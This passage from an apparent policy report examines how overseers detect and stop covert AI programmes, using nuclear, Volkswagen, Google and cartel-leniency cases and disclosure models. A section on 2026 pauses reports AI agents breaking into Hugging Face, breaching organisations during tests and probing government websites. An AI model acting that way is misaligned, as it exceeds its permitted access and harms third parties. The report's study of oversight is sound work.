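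Passing an audit lowers the probability that a company has a secret programme, but how far depends on the share of programmes the audit would catch. Suppose the probability is 30 per cent before the audit. If the audit would catch 80 per cent of programmes and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest companies, a pass lowers the probability to about 8 per cent. If it would catch only 10 per cent, because it covers only the models the company has handed over, a pass lowers the probability to 29 per cent, with the same false-alarm rate.

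An auditor who reports a clean result should also estimate how likely the audit was to find a secret programme if one existed. The best way to estimate this is to plant known problems, as Marks and colleagues did, and count how many the auditors find. Nobody seems to have such an estimate yet for a hidden project inside a real company.

### When officials explain the evidence away

A well-run investigation can still achieve nothing, because the officials who receive its findings may prefer a convenient interpretation. A regulator may depend on the company for expertise, and a government may not want to embarrass an ally or hold back a national champion.

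Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) makes this accusation about South Korea. The IAEA's governing board could have referred the country to the UN Security Council in November 2004. According to the article, the United States lost interest in a referral after European governments reached an agreement with Iran, which removed any chance of sending Iran's case to the Council too. The American secretary of state then told Seoul that he would accept its explanation, the article says. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that South Korea had also lobbied hard against a referral.

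The board also had respectable reasons. The quantities were tiny, the work seemed to have stopped, and South Korea was by then cooperating and had tightened its controls. Politics and the evidence favoured the same outcome, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome which of them decided it. A case involving a close ally with several kilograms of enriched uranium would have been a harder test.

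Deciding how much doubt to accept requires some political judgement. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number according to how much doubt it would accept, and neither number came from seismology. He warns that opponents of an agreement can also exploit doubt by treating every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is hopeless. After an inspection like the one at Kumchang-ri, people who dislike the result can always say that the real site is elsewhere, which is occasionally true.

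The South Korean case suggests a partial remedy. The agency's staff reported what they had established and what they could not confirm, and the board then decided separately what to do. The staff's report became public on the day the board reached its conclusion. The board could be lenient, but it could not erase the finding of plutonium particles, and critics could still compare its decision with the evidence years later.

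An AI regulator could copy this separation and add to it. Before hearing the company's explanation, investigators would write down how confident they were and what evidence would change their minds. If their confidence fell sharply without such evidence, a reviewer could ask why. Investigators who disagreed with the finding would have a right to attach a dissent. A second overseer, such as a court or a legislative committee, would receive the full finding at the same time as the officials who choose the response.

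None of this would force a government to act if it were determined not to. If the same ministers control the investigators, the reviewers and the classified file, they can suppress the finding. A treaty partner may then be the only overseer with a reason to pursue the matter, and it would need its own inspection rights. The British and American teams never obtained such rights at Russia's military laboratories.

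## Pressures that make an organisation stop

Once an overseer has good evidence of a covert programme, somebody has to make the people running it stop. This is fairly easy when a team has hidden the work from the company's leaders, who can dismiss the team and take away its chips. It is much harder when those leaders or a government are behind the programme, because they will usually stop only if they stand to lose more by continuing than they hope to gain.

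| Who applies the pressure | What they can threaten | How quickly it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Refusing permission to sell, fines | A refusal bites at once, a fine after months or years |
| Prosecutors | Prison for individuals, fines for the company | Usually years |
| Staff | Refusing the work, resigning, telling the press | Weeks to months |
| Customers | Cancelling or not renewing contracts | Often only at renewal |
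| Suppliers | Withholding chips, rented computing or equipment | Hours for rented computing, months or years for chips |
| Investors | Selling shares, refusing new money, replacing directors | Days, once they know |
| Other states | Ending aid, trade or military protection, sabotage, force | Months for diplomacy, less for an attack |

Customers, investors and most employees cannot punish what they don't know about. Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in the two trading days after American regulators accused it of cheating in September 2015, but the cheating had already gone on for years without troubling shareholders. While a programme is secret, the pressure has to come from the few outsiders who know about it, such as a regulator, a supplier or another government.

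### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, which was about to tighten its limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that harm the lungs. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement with the Justice Department, supervisors realised that they could not design an engine that would both meet the new limits and sell well. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the official test, in which a car follows a published pattern of speeds on rollers, and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. When some engineers objected that autumn, a supervisor told them to carry on and not to get caught.

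In March 2014 Volkswagen learned that researchers at West Virginia University had tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the third, a BMW, met its targets, so Volkswagen could hardly argue that the standard was impossible to meet.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked Volkswagen to explain the results and ran more tests. In April 2014 the task force Volkswagen had set up to prepare its answers showed a supervisor what the company might have to pay per car if the regulators discovered the software. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and in October employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference. The company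 also gave customers a software update that it described as an improvement. The update was meant to help the cars recognise a test more reliably by checking the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers.

The regulators asked more specific questions and eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which Volkswagen could not sell in the United States without an EPA certificate. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB the next day. The script still concealed the software, but at the meeting an employee disobeyed it and told the regulators that some cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers and on the road. On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted that Volkswagen had installed a "defeat device", the legal term for such software, but gave the false impression that he had not known about it. The EPA announced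 the violation on 18 September.

The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a press release from that day, gives a simpler account, in which Volkswagen confessed after the agencies demanded an explanation. But they had been demanding one for more than a year. Volkswagen could not explain the road test results honestly without confessing, so it lied for 17 months. The prospect of fines did not stop it, although the task force had spelled out that risk in April 2014. The threat to the certificates was more serious, because Volkswagen could not sell the next year's cars without them. Even then, supervisors approved another lie, and the immediate cause of the confession was an employee's refusal to tell it.

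Volkswagen might have confessed eventually without that employee, since it could not sell the cars, but what happened with its larger, 3.0-litre diesels is a reason for doubt. In January 2015 CARB said it would not approve the 2016 versions until Audi, the Volkswagen subsidiary that made the engines, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely said so in March, and CARB approved the cars a day later. The regulators had made much the same threat over the smaller cars, but for those they had road measurements that any explanation had to fit, whereas for the larger ones they relied on Audi's word. The EPA tested diesel models more widely that autumn and accused Volkswagen again on 2 November. The company denied it the same day, and Audi admitted it on 19 November.

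The pressure also led employees to destroy evidence. As Volkswagen prepared to confess, one of its lawyers told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should "check" what they had. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

Volkswagen's large penalties all came after its admission. In June 2016 it agreed to a $14.7 billion settlement, mostly to buy back cars. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, it accepted a further $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties in January 2017, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison that year, one for seven years. Most of the others stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the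 United States.

### Maven and Dragonfly

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The contract became public in March 2018, and more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that management resisted at first but backed down as the revolt grew and several employees resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

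Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China, was closer to a covert programme. Only a few hundred employees knew about it when the news site The Intercept exposed it in August 2018. The Intercept later reported that the project's leaders had kept Google's privacy and security reviewers out of important meetings, although their job was to examine such products. About 1,400 employees signed a protest letter, and Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to end the project.

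According to The Intercept, Google's own privacy staff were decisive in stopping Dragonfly. The project's team had been studying searches that people in China made on a website Google owned there. When the privacy staff found out, they objected, and the team lost access to the data and had to halt most of its work by December. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. Exposure seems to have worked partly by informing staff who could cut off something the project needed. An AI company's safety staff would have similar power if copying model weights or booking a large block of chips required their approval.

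The effect of the 2018 protests on Google's military work faded. In December 2022 the company won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition in AI, as The Next Web recounts. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 600 employees asked Google on 27 April 2026 to refuse a deal for classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Their main argument, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, was that Google could not see how the Pentagon used its models on networks cut off from the internet.

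Google signed the contract the same day. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the contract gives Google no right to veto the government's operational decisions, and that Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The 600 signatories made up well under 1 per cent of the workforce, compared with roughly 4 per cent in 2018, though the earlier letter had gathered signatures for weeks. Staff may still have some influence. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* relays a Bloomberg report that in February Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

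Staff can also put pressure on an overseer. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again within five days. A board that suspected its leaders of hiding a programme would have to consider the risk of a similar revolt.

### South Korea and the French plant

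Park Chung-hee, South Korea's president, secretly began a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country. To get plutonium, his government negotiated to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would extract it from used reactor fuel. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) uses declassified records to reconstruct how the US government stopped the purchase.

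American officials began to piece together evidence of South Korea's programme in the autumn of 1974. They spoke to the suppliers before making their main demand of Seoul. France said it would not object to a cancellation if the French company Saint-Gobain recovered its costs. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, supported the Americans. India had already embarrassed Canada by using a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Partly because of Canadian pressure, South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, committing itself to use nuclear technology peacefully and accept international inspection.

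In September the acting foreign minister refused to cancel the plant, saying it was for research and that Japan was doing the same. The next month South Korea's ambassador argued that the plant was too small to matter. Robert Ingersoll, the American deputy secretary of state, then told him it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador called the figure "devastating" and conceded that Seoul might have to cancel.

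The United States backed its argument against South Korea's reprocessing plant with financial pressure. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum from Lodal and Elliott to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, outlined a warning that South Korea could lose a loan for Kori-2, its second American-built power reactor, because of the plant. Another memorandum, in the National Security Archive's collection, put the credits at stake at $249 million and noted that Congress was unlikely to approve them unless South Korea gave up the plant.

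By December 1975 South Korea was asking what nuclear help it would receive if it cancelled its planned reprocessing plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Canada refused to sell South Korea a reactor without an assurance that the plant would not go ahead, and the two countries signed an agreement in January 1976. An American cable held by the National Security Archive records a South Korean official called Nam telling the Americans that the Canadian deal was his major concern. He added that a minister now accepted that reprocessing would be far too expensive, but that Seoul still needed assurances of American help.

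History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that they had struck a "knockout blow". The pressure did stop the French plant, about ten months after the State Department settled on that aim, but it did not end President Park's nuclear ambitions. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes a continuing programme, to which the United States responded by threatening to break the alliance.

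Several circumstances favoured the Americans. South Korea depended on them for its defence, few countries sold what it needed, and those countries agreed to act together. The talks were also private, so Park could back down without public humiliation.

### Studies of nuclear reversal

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, together with his own list of American sanctions over nuclear weapons. He found that countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme after the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made such sanctions much more likely. He also found that sanctions mostly failed to stop programmes that were already under way.

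He explains both results as a selection effect. Governments with a lot to lose from sanctions no longer start nuclear weapons programmes, so the ones that do are mostly isolated regimes that sanctions barely hurt. Suppose 100 governments are considering a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 80 of them. The United States then sanctions the other 20, and two give up. The success rate among sanctioned governments is 10 per cent, although the policy has stopped 82 of the 100.

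Miller's comparison cannot rule out every other explanation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also gaining members in the 1970s, and countries that depend on American trade often have American military protection and less need for a bomb. His case studies of South Korea and Taiwan help, because the records show that American threats influenced decisions, but both countries were unusually dependent allies.

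Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) uses statistics and case studies to compare countries that gave up their nuclear weapons programmes with those that continued. Countries were more likely to stop when the United States offered them rewards while also threatening force. A change of leader also made stopping more likely. South Korea fits the first finding only partly, since Washington paired its offers with threats to loans and the alliance but never threatened to attack. The effect of such offers is also hard to measure, because governments tend to make them to countries they think they can persuade, some of which might have stopped anyway.

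Both studies cover only programmes that somebody has discovered. They miss some successes, because a government that quietly gives in may leave no public trace. South Korea's retreat became well documented only after the United States declassified its files. The studies may also miss failures, because a programme that nobody has found may have carried on despite every threat. Nobody knows whether they miss more successes or more failures. They are better evidence of how known programmes respond to pressure than of how many hidden ones pressure ends.

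Miller's result suggests that penalties for AI companies should be credible and announced early, before the companies have spent years on work they would have to abandon. It also suggests judging a law partly by the programmes it prevents from starting, though these are very hard to count.

### Levers over AI developers

The most severe penalties in American law are for weapons themselves. Developing or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon can bring life in prison, as can helping a foreign state to do so. A similar law covers chemical weapons. But model weights are neither a germ nor a toxin, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the team intended someone to make a weapon. A team that trained a dangerous model out of curiosity, or to sell it to a government later, might escape punishment. Another federal law forbids teaching people to make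 weapons of mass destruction, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, but it applies only if the teacher intends or knows that their students will use the information for a violent crime.

Prosecutors may therefore find it easier to charge a developer with lying about a dangerous capability than with building it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the part of the Clean Air Act on vehicle emissions contained no criminal penalties, and prosecutors instead convicted Volkswagen of conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The federal false-statements law allows up to five years in prison for knowingly lying to a federal agency. It would not normally cover a false report to California's Office of Emergency Services, for which SB 53 provides only civil penalties.

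Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20 years in prison for anyone caught developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Prison punishes the individuals responsible, whereas shareholders pay most of a company's fine. Scher guesses that a treaty criminalising frontier AI research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He cites a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which found that the likelihood of being caught deters crime more than the length of the sentence. The people who ignored such a ban would also be the most determined, and building a weapons tool takes far fewer people than building a leading model. Sanders's proposal might not cover such a tool.

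Market access is the nearest equivalent to Volkswagen's certificates. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Losing access would hurt a company that sells a great deal in Europe. But restricting a model that the company keeps to itself would not reduce its sales, so the Commission would need grounds to act against the company's public models too. The United States has no certificate for AI models that a regulator could withhold.

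Suppliers could act faster. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account within hours, but the largest providers have invested in the companies they serve, so they may hesitate. Nvidia could stop selling new chips, but installed chips would keep running. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, as Tom's Hardware reports, but he also called such fears a distraction. Suppliers could do little about a team that fine-tunes a copied model on eight chips it already has.

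### What a fine is worth

For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's 3 per cent cap allows a fine of up to $600 million. If the managers put the chance of discovery at 10 per cent, the expected fine is

0.10 × $600 million = $60 million.

If the fine is $600 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, a company that cared only about money would go ahead if it expected to gain more than $60 million. To deter a project worth $1 billion at the same chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, half the company's turnover. A $600 million fine would not deter that project even if discovery were certain. Under SB 53's cap of $1 million, a single violation adds at most $100,000 to the expected cost.

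Companies seldom pay the maximum. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department sued Toyota for $58 billion over emissions and settled for a $34 million penalty and other terms. The Clean Air Act requires courts to consider whether a penalty would put the violator out of business. IAV, an engineering firm that helped with Volkswagen's software, faced a fine of at least $58 million under even a lenient calculation of the sentencing guidelines. The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* reduced it to $35 million because paying more would have endangered the firm's survival. An AI start-up with billions from investors and no sales could afford a large fine, but the EU maximum for it would be only €15 million.

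Real managers also worry about their reputation, their jobs and prison, so $60 million understates the deterrent. A scandal could cost a company more in lost customers than any regulator could fine it. But these losses also depend on discovery, so they won't deter managers who think they will never be caught.

The calculation changes once a programme is running. Confessing could cost the company $600 million for certain, while staying silent has an expected cost of $60 million. Doubling the maximum fine doubles both figures, so silence still has a tenth of the expected cost. Volkswagen's supervisors faced a similar choice in April 2014 and stayed silent. Heavier fines may discourage companies from starting a programme without giving those that already have one any reason to confess. Overseers can change that by making discovery more likely or by promising a lower penalty to companies that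 confess.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, which the Associated Press linked to agents that had probed US government websites.

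These pauses show that a leading developer can stop expensive work quickly when its managers want to. They also weaken the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, although most were short. It is hard to say which pressure mattered most, because the companies faced embarrassment, possible lawsuits and growing political attention as well as frightening results.

The pauses reveal much less about covert programmes, because managers knew about the work, chose what to stop and announced it themselves. Nobody had to prove that the work existed or overcome a denial, as regulators spent 17 months doing with Volkswagen. Outsiders also could not independently confirm that the chips were idle. A dishonest company could announce a pause in its declared training and give the freed computing power to a hidden team.

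### Threatening sabotage

A government that cannot rely on another country's courts or regulators might threaten to sabotage that country's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that the major powers are already moving towards such a stand-off, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Knowing this, no state would try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making the arrangement more stable by having states agree which steps would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities, and consider mutual inspections.

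The proposal accounts for the possibility that a state may fear a rival's AI enough to use force, with or without a treaty. It also needs no international court and, at least at first, no agreement. Its critics mostly doubt that states could carry out the threat safely. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, questioned in 2025 whether sabotage would reliably stop a large project, and warned that attacks could escalate into a wider conflict. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough, so they might miss a breakthrough or attack over one that had not happened.

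Arnold's objection is especially strong for covert programmes, because a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found. The threat of sabotage gives governments another reason to hide their work and spread it over many small sites, which would make a mistaken attack more likely. Bombing large data centres would not stop a pathogen-design model that runs in an ordinary office.

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, to keep Iraq from making plutonium. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses Iraqi sources to show that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Saddam Hussein's nuclear effort had been hesitant until then. After the attack Saddam gave the effort firm support, and Iraqi scientists turned to enriching uranium in secret. Foreign governments did not learn the extent of that work until after the 1991 Gulf War.

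## Assurances that make stopping acceptable

Threats may not be enough to stop a covert programme, because the people running it must also believe that they will be better off if they stop. An overseer who has spent months threatening them will have trouble convincing them of that.

### The assurance dilemma

In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), political scientist Reid Pauly reports that American threats against other states have worked between 18 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on how researchers count. The usual explanation for a failure is that the target doubted the threat or thought it could bear the pain. Pauly argues that threats also fail because some targets believe them but expect to suffer whatever they do, so they have no reason to comply.

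Governments often strengthen a threat in ways that weaken the promise that goes with it. For example, a president who persuades the legislature to write sanctions into law makes the threat more believable, but may then be unable to lift the sanctions alone. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. He gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment after complying, with a remedy for each:

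- The government making the threat may have several complaints and a single punishment for all of them, so settling one brings no relief. It can attach a separate punishment to each demand.
- A parliament or an ally may punish the target anyway. The government can win that party over or keep it out of the talks.
- A confession may reveal something new and provoke further demands. The government can show the target how much it already knows.

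Pauly tests the argument on South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, using archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. In South Africa, giving up the bomb would not have ended the sanctions, because they were also directed at apartheid. Iraq admitted in the 1990s only what it thought inspectors already knew, and its leaders concluded that no admission would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015, after American negotiators had separated that issue from their complaints about its missiles and foreign policy. Pauly says Iran negotiated only once the threat of an Israeli attack had receded, which is hard to explain if threats alone persuaded it to do so.

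Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 out of fear after the American invasion of Iraq, though no one had tried to reassure it. A defender of the usual explanation could cite this. Pauly accepts that fear prompted the cutback, but points out that it was partial and that Iran moved to work it could more easily deny. Fear alone may therefore drive a covert programme further out of sight.

His evidence has other limits. He relies mainly on leaders' own statements to judge how far they trusted a promise, and leaders may exaggerate their distrust to get better terms. He also counts concessions in 15 of 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes by threats, but some of those concessions were temporary, and he doesn't treat the success rate as support for his theory. The case studies make it plausible that distrust blocked some agreements, but they can't show how often it did.

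### When disclosure pays

The choice between silence and disclosure depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that an overseer discovers the programme, F the loss if that happens, b the value the organisation gives up by stopping, and d the loss that disclosure itself brings. Carrying on is worth b − pF, and disclosing is worth −d. The organisation therefore discloses and stops when

pF > b + d.

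Suppose an organisation has a 20 per cent chance of being caught running a secret programme and would lose $10 billion if it were. Its expected loss from discovery is $2 billion. Giving up the programme would cost it $1 billion, and disclosing it would cost another $2 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost business. Stopping would therefore cost $3 billion, so the organisation stays silent. If an overseer can reduce the cost of disclosure below $1 billion, stopping becomes the less expensive choice. If the overseer cannot reduce that cost, it would have to raise the chance of discovery above 30 per cent instead.

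These figures assume that the organisation trusts the promise of a lower loss. Suppose it sees a chance q that the overseer will break the promise, or that somebody else will, and that it will suffer the full loss F after all. The condition becomes

(p − q)F > b + (1 − q)d.

With d at $0.5 billion, a q of just over 5 per cent is enough to keep the organisation silent. If q equals p, the left side is zero, and no penalty is large enough to make the organisation disclose. A heavier penalty makes silence riskier, but it also increases what the organisation loses if it trusts a promise that is then broken.

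The model leaves out the option of stopping quietly and destroying the evidence. The organisation gives up b whether it discloses or stops quietly, so it only has to compare d with the expected loss from later discovery. If a quiet stop would cut the risk of discovery to 4 per cent, that loss would be $0.4 billion, slightly less than the cost of disclosing if d is $0.5 billion. A quiet stop is better than no stop, but the overseer cannot check that the work has ended or that nobody kept a copy of the model.

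The model also treats an organisation as a single actor, although its executives, shareholders and engineers each have a different p, F, b and d. An engineer, for example, may gain nothing from the programme but lose a career over it. All of them are guessing at these figures. Leaders who believe they are racing a dangerous rival may value the programme so highly that no realistic assurance would change their minds.

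### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi's government sought nuclear weapons from the 1970s. American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986 and hit one of his homes, but the nuclear work continued. In 1988 Libyan agents blew up an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing the 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. By the early 1990s Libya was under sanctions for terrorism as well as for its weapons, and the United States wanted Gaddafi gone.

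In 1998 Washington and London separated the Lockerbie dispute from the dispute over Libya's weapons, according to Pauly. The United Nations would lift its sanctions if Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial, while American sanctions would depend on Libya's weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and secret talks began the next month. William Burns, the American diplomat who led them from 2001, told the Libyans that Washington had no interest in overthrowing their government, but Gaddafi was not convinced. In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology, between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

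In early 2003, Gaddafi's son Seif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya was interested in "clearing the air" about its weapons. Talks began in March, shortly before American and British forces invaded Iraq. Seif later said his father "suspected an ambush", in which Libya would disarm and get nothing in return.

That October, American and British intelligence officers tracked centrifuge parts from the Khan network aboard a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. The owner diverted the ship to Taranto, in Italy, where officials removed the containers. Within weeks Libya was showing its sites to American and British experts. The seizure made further denial nearly useless. It may also have reassured Gaddafi, since Pauly reports that the two governments shared intelligence on the Khan network to persuade him that he would reveal little new by confessing. The two governments also excluded officials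 who might have wrecked the talks.

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In January 2004 an American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents to Tennessee, and in March a ship took away more than 1,000 tonnes, including missiles and launchers.

The promised benefits came in stages. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libya had agreed to pay up to $10 million for each Lockerbie victim in instalments, each due when a particular sanction or listing ended. This gave the victims' families, who had lobbied hard for sanctions, a financial interest in having them lifted. But Libyan officials complained that the rewards were slow, and in 2009 they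 delayed shipping out the country's last highly enriched uranium for about a month.

Because of the timing, people disagree about what persuaded Gaddafi. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, and American forces had captured Saddam Hussein six days before the announcement. Flynt Leverett, who had worked on Libya at the White House, argued in 2004 that the offer to end sanctions had been decisive. Pauly finds that the invasion made Gaddafi ask for more assurance instead of simply giving in. Both pressures were present throughout 2003, so the sequence of events can't separate their effects, but it does count against the idea that the invasion was enough by itself.

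In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Gaddafi. NATO aircraft began bombing his forces in March, with UN Security Council approval, and rebels killed him in October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already concluded that the 2003 deal was a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Pauly also writes that the United States and Britain reneged on their bargain.

Others reply that the deal promised Libya better relations, not protection from an uprising, and that Libya had no bomb to give up. It had only one group of nine centrifuges working by 2002, so keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi. Both replies are reasonable, but neither would reassure a ruler deciding whether to disarm. Iran still made its own agreement less than four years after Gaddafi's death, so Libya's example did not make assurance impossible. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018, which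 gave the next government asked to disarm another reason for doubt.

Gaddafi had not fully kept his side either. After his fall, the new government declared chemical weapons that he had hidden from inspectors. An assurance for an AI developer should avoid some of this trouble by stating how long it lasts, which authorities it binds, and which later discoveries would cancel it.

### Leniency for cartels

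Companies in a cartel secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Competition authorities get some of them to confess by offering leniency, a reduced penalty set in advance for the first to report the violation. The US Justice Department began a leniency programme in 1978, but prosecutors decided each case at their discretion, and only about one company a year applied.

In August 1993 the department made the reward predictable. A company that reports a cartel before an investigation begins, and meets the published conditions, automatically escapes criminal prosecution. So do its directors and employees if they admit their part and cooperate. A company may still qualify after an investigation starts if prosecutors do not yet have enough evidence to convict it. The company must leave the cartel, confess fully, help prosecutors and compensate victims where possible. It must not have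 forced others to take part or clearly led the scheme. Applications soon rose to more than one a month.

Only the first company to confess gets full protection, so that each member of a cartel has to worry that another is already talking. If every member could confess at any time and pay no fine, each could safely stay silent until investigators arrived. After the French company Rhône-Poulenc reported a worldwide vitamins cartel, it avoided a criminal fine in the United States, while its partner Hoffmann-La Roche agreed in 1999 to pay $500 million.

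Measuring the effect of leniency is difficult because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, the economist Nathan Miller (2009) reasoned that if leniency works, discoveries should jump just after the new rules, as existing cartels confess, and then fall below their old level, as fewer cartels form. Twenty years of American cases fitted this pattern. This is encouraging for predictable leniency but doesn't prove that it works, because the later fall could also mean that the surviving cartels had learned to hide better, and other changes in enforcement may have contributed. Steffen Brenner (2009) found no sign that the European Commission's first leniency programme, which began in 1996 and offered less certain rewards, made collusion harder.

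Companies can also exploit leniency programmes. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) uses a mathematical model to show that companies might form "sacrificial cartels" in minor products and confess to those, to make convictions in more valuable products less likely. An AI developer might similarly confess to a small undeclared experiment, hoping investigators will leave a larger project alone. Leniency should therefore cover only what the company discloses, and a deliberate omission should cancel it.

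A covert programme inside one company also lacks a rival conspirator who might confess first. An overseer could create a similar race to report by offering protection to the first contractor, cloud provider or executive who comes forward. A chief executive who knows that the head of infrastructure can escape prosecution by reporting first has much less reason to wait.

As of late 2026, neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act provides a fixed penalty reduction for a developer that confesses first. The European Commission may reduce a fine for a developer that cooperates, but managers can't calculate the reduction in advance because it depends on an official's later judgement.

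### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists went months without pay, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. From 1994 it paid former weapons scientists, including staff of Biopreparat's old institutes, to work on civilian research. A similar centre opened in Ukraine, and the US Department of Energy ran its own programmes.

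In a study published in 2005, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. This is some evidence that the grants helped, but saying you would consider such work is very different from taking it, and the scientists who won grants may already have had better prospects at home.

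A 2007 review of one Energy Department programme by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, was less favourable. It covered 97 projects involving about 6,450 people, more than half of whom had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit young scientists, so the programme was partly renewing the weapons workforce it was meant to wind down.

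Paid work would probably matter less to AI engineers, who can usually find another job. They are more likely to fear prosecution, losing shares or a visa, and a reputation that puts off other employers. But a few specialists, such as biologists hired for the hidden project, might have fewer options. Paying 50 people $500,000 a year for two years would cost $50 million, much less than the losses in the disclosure example. The overseer should first confirm from records who worked on the programme, and set a date for the payments to end.

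### When restraint depends on rivals

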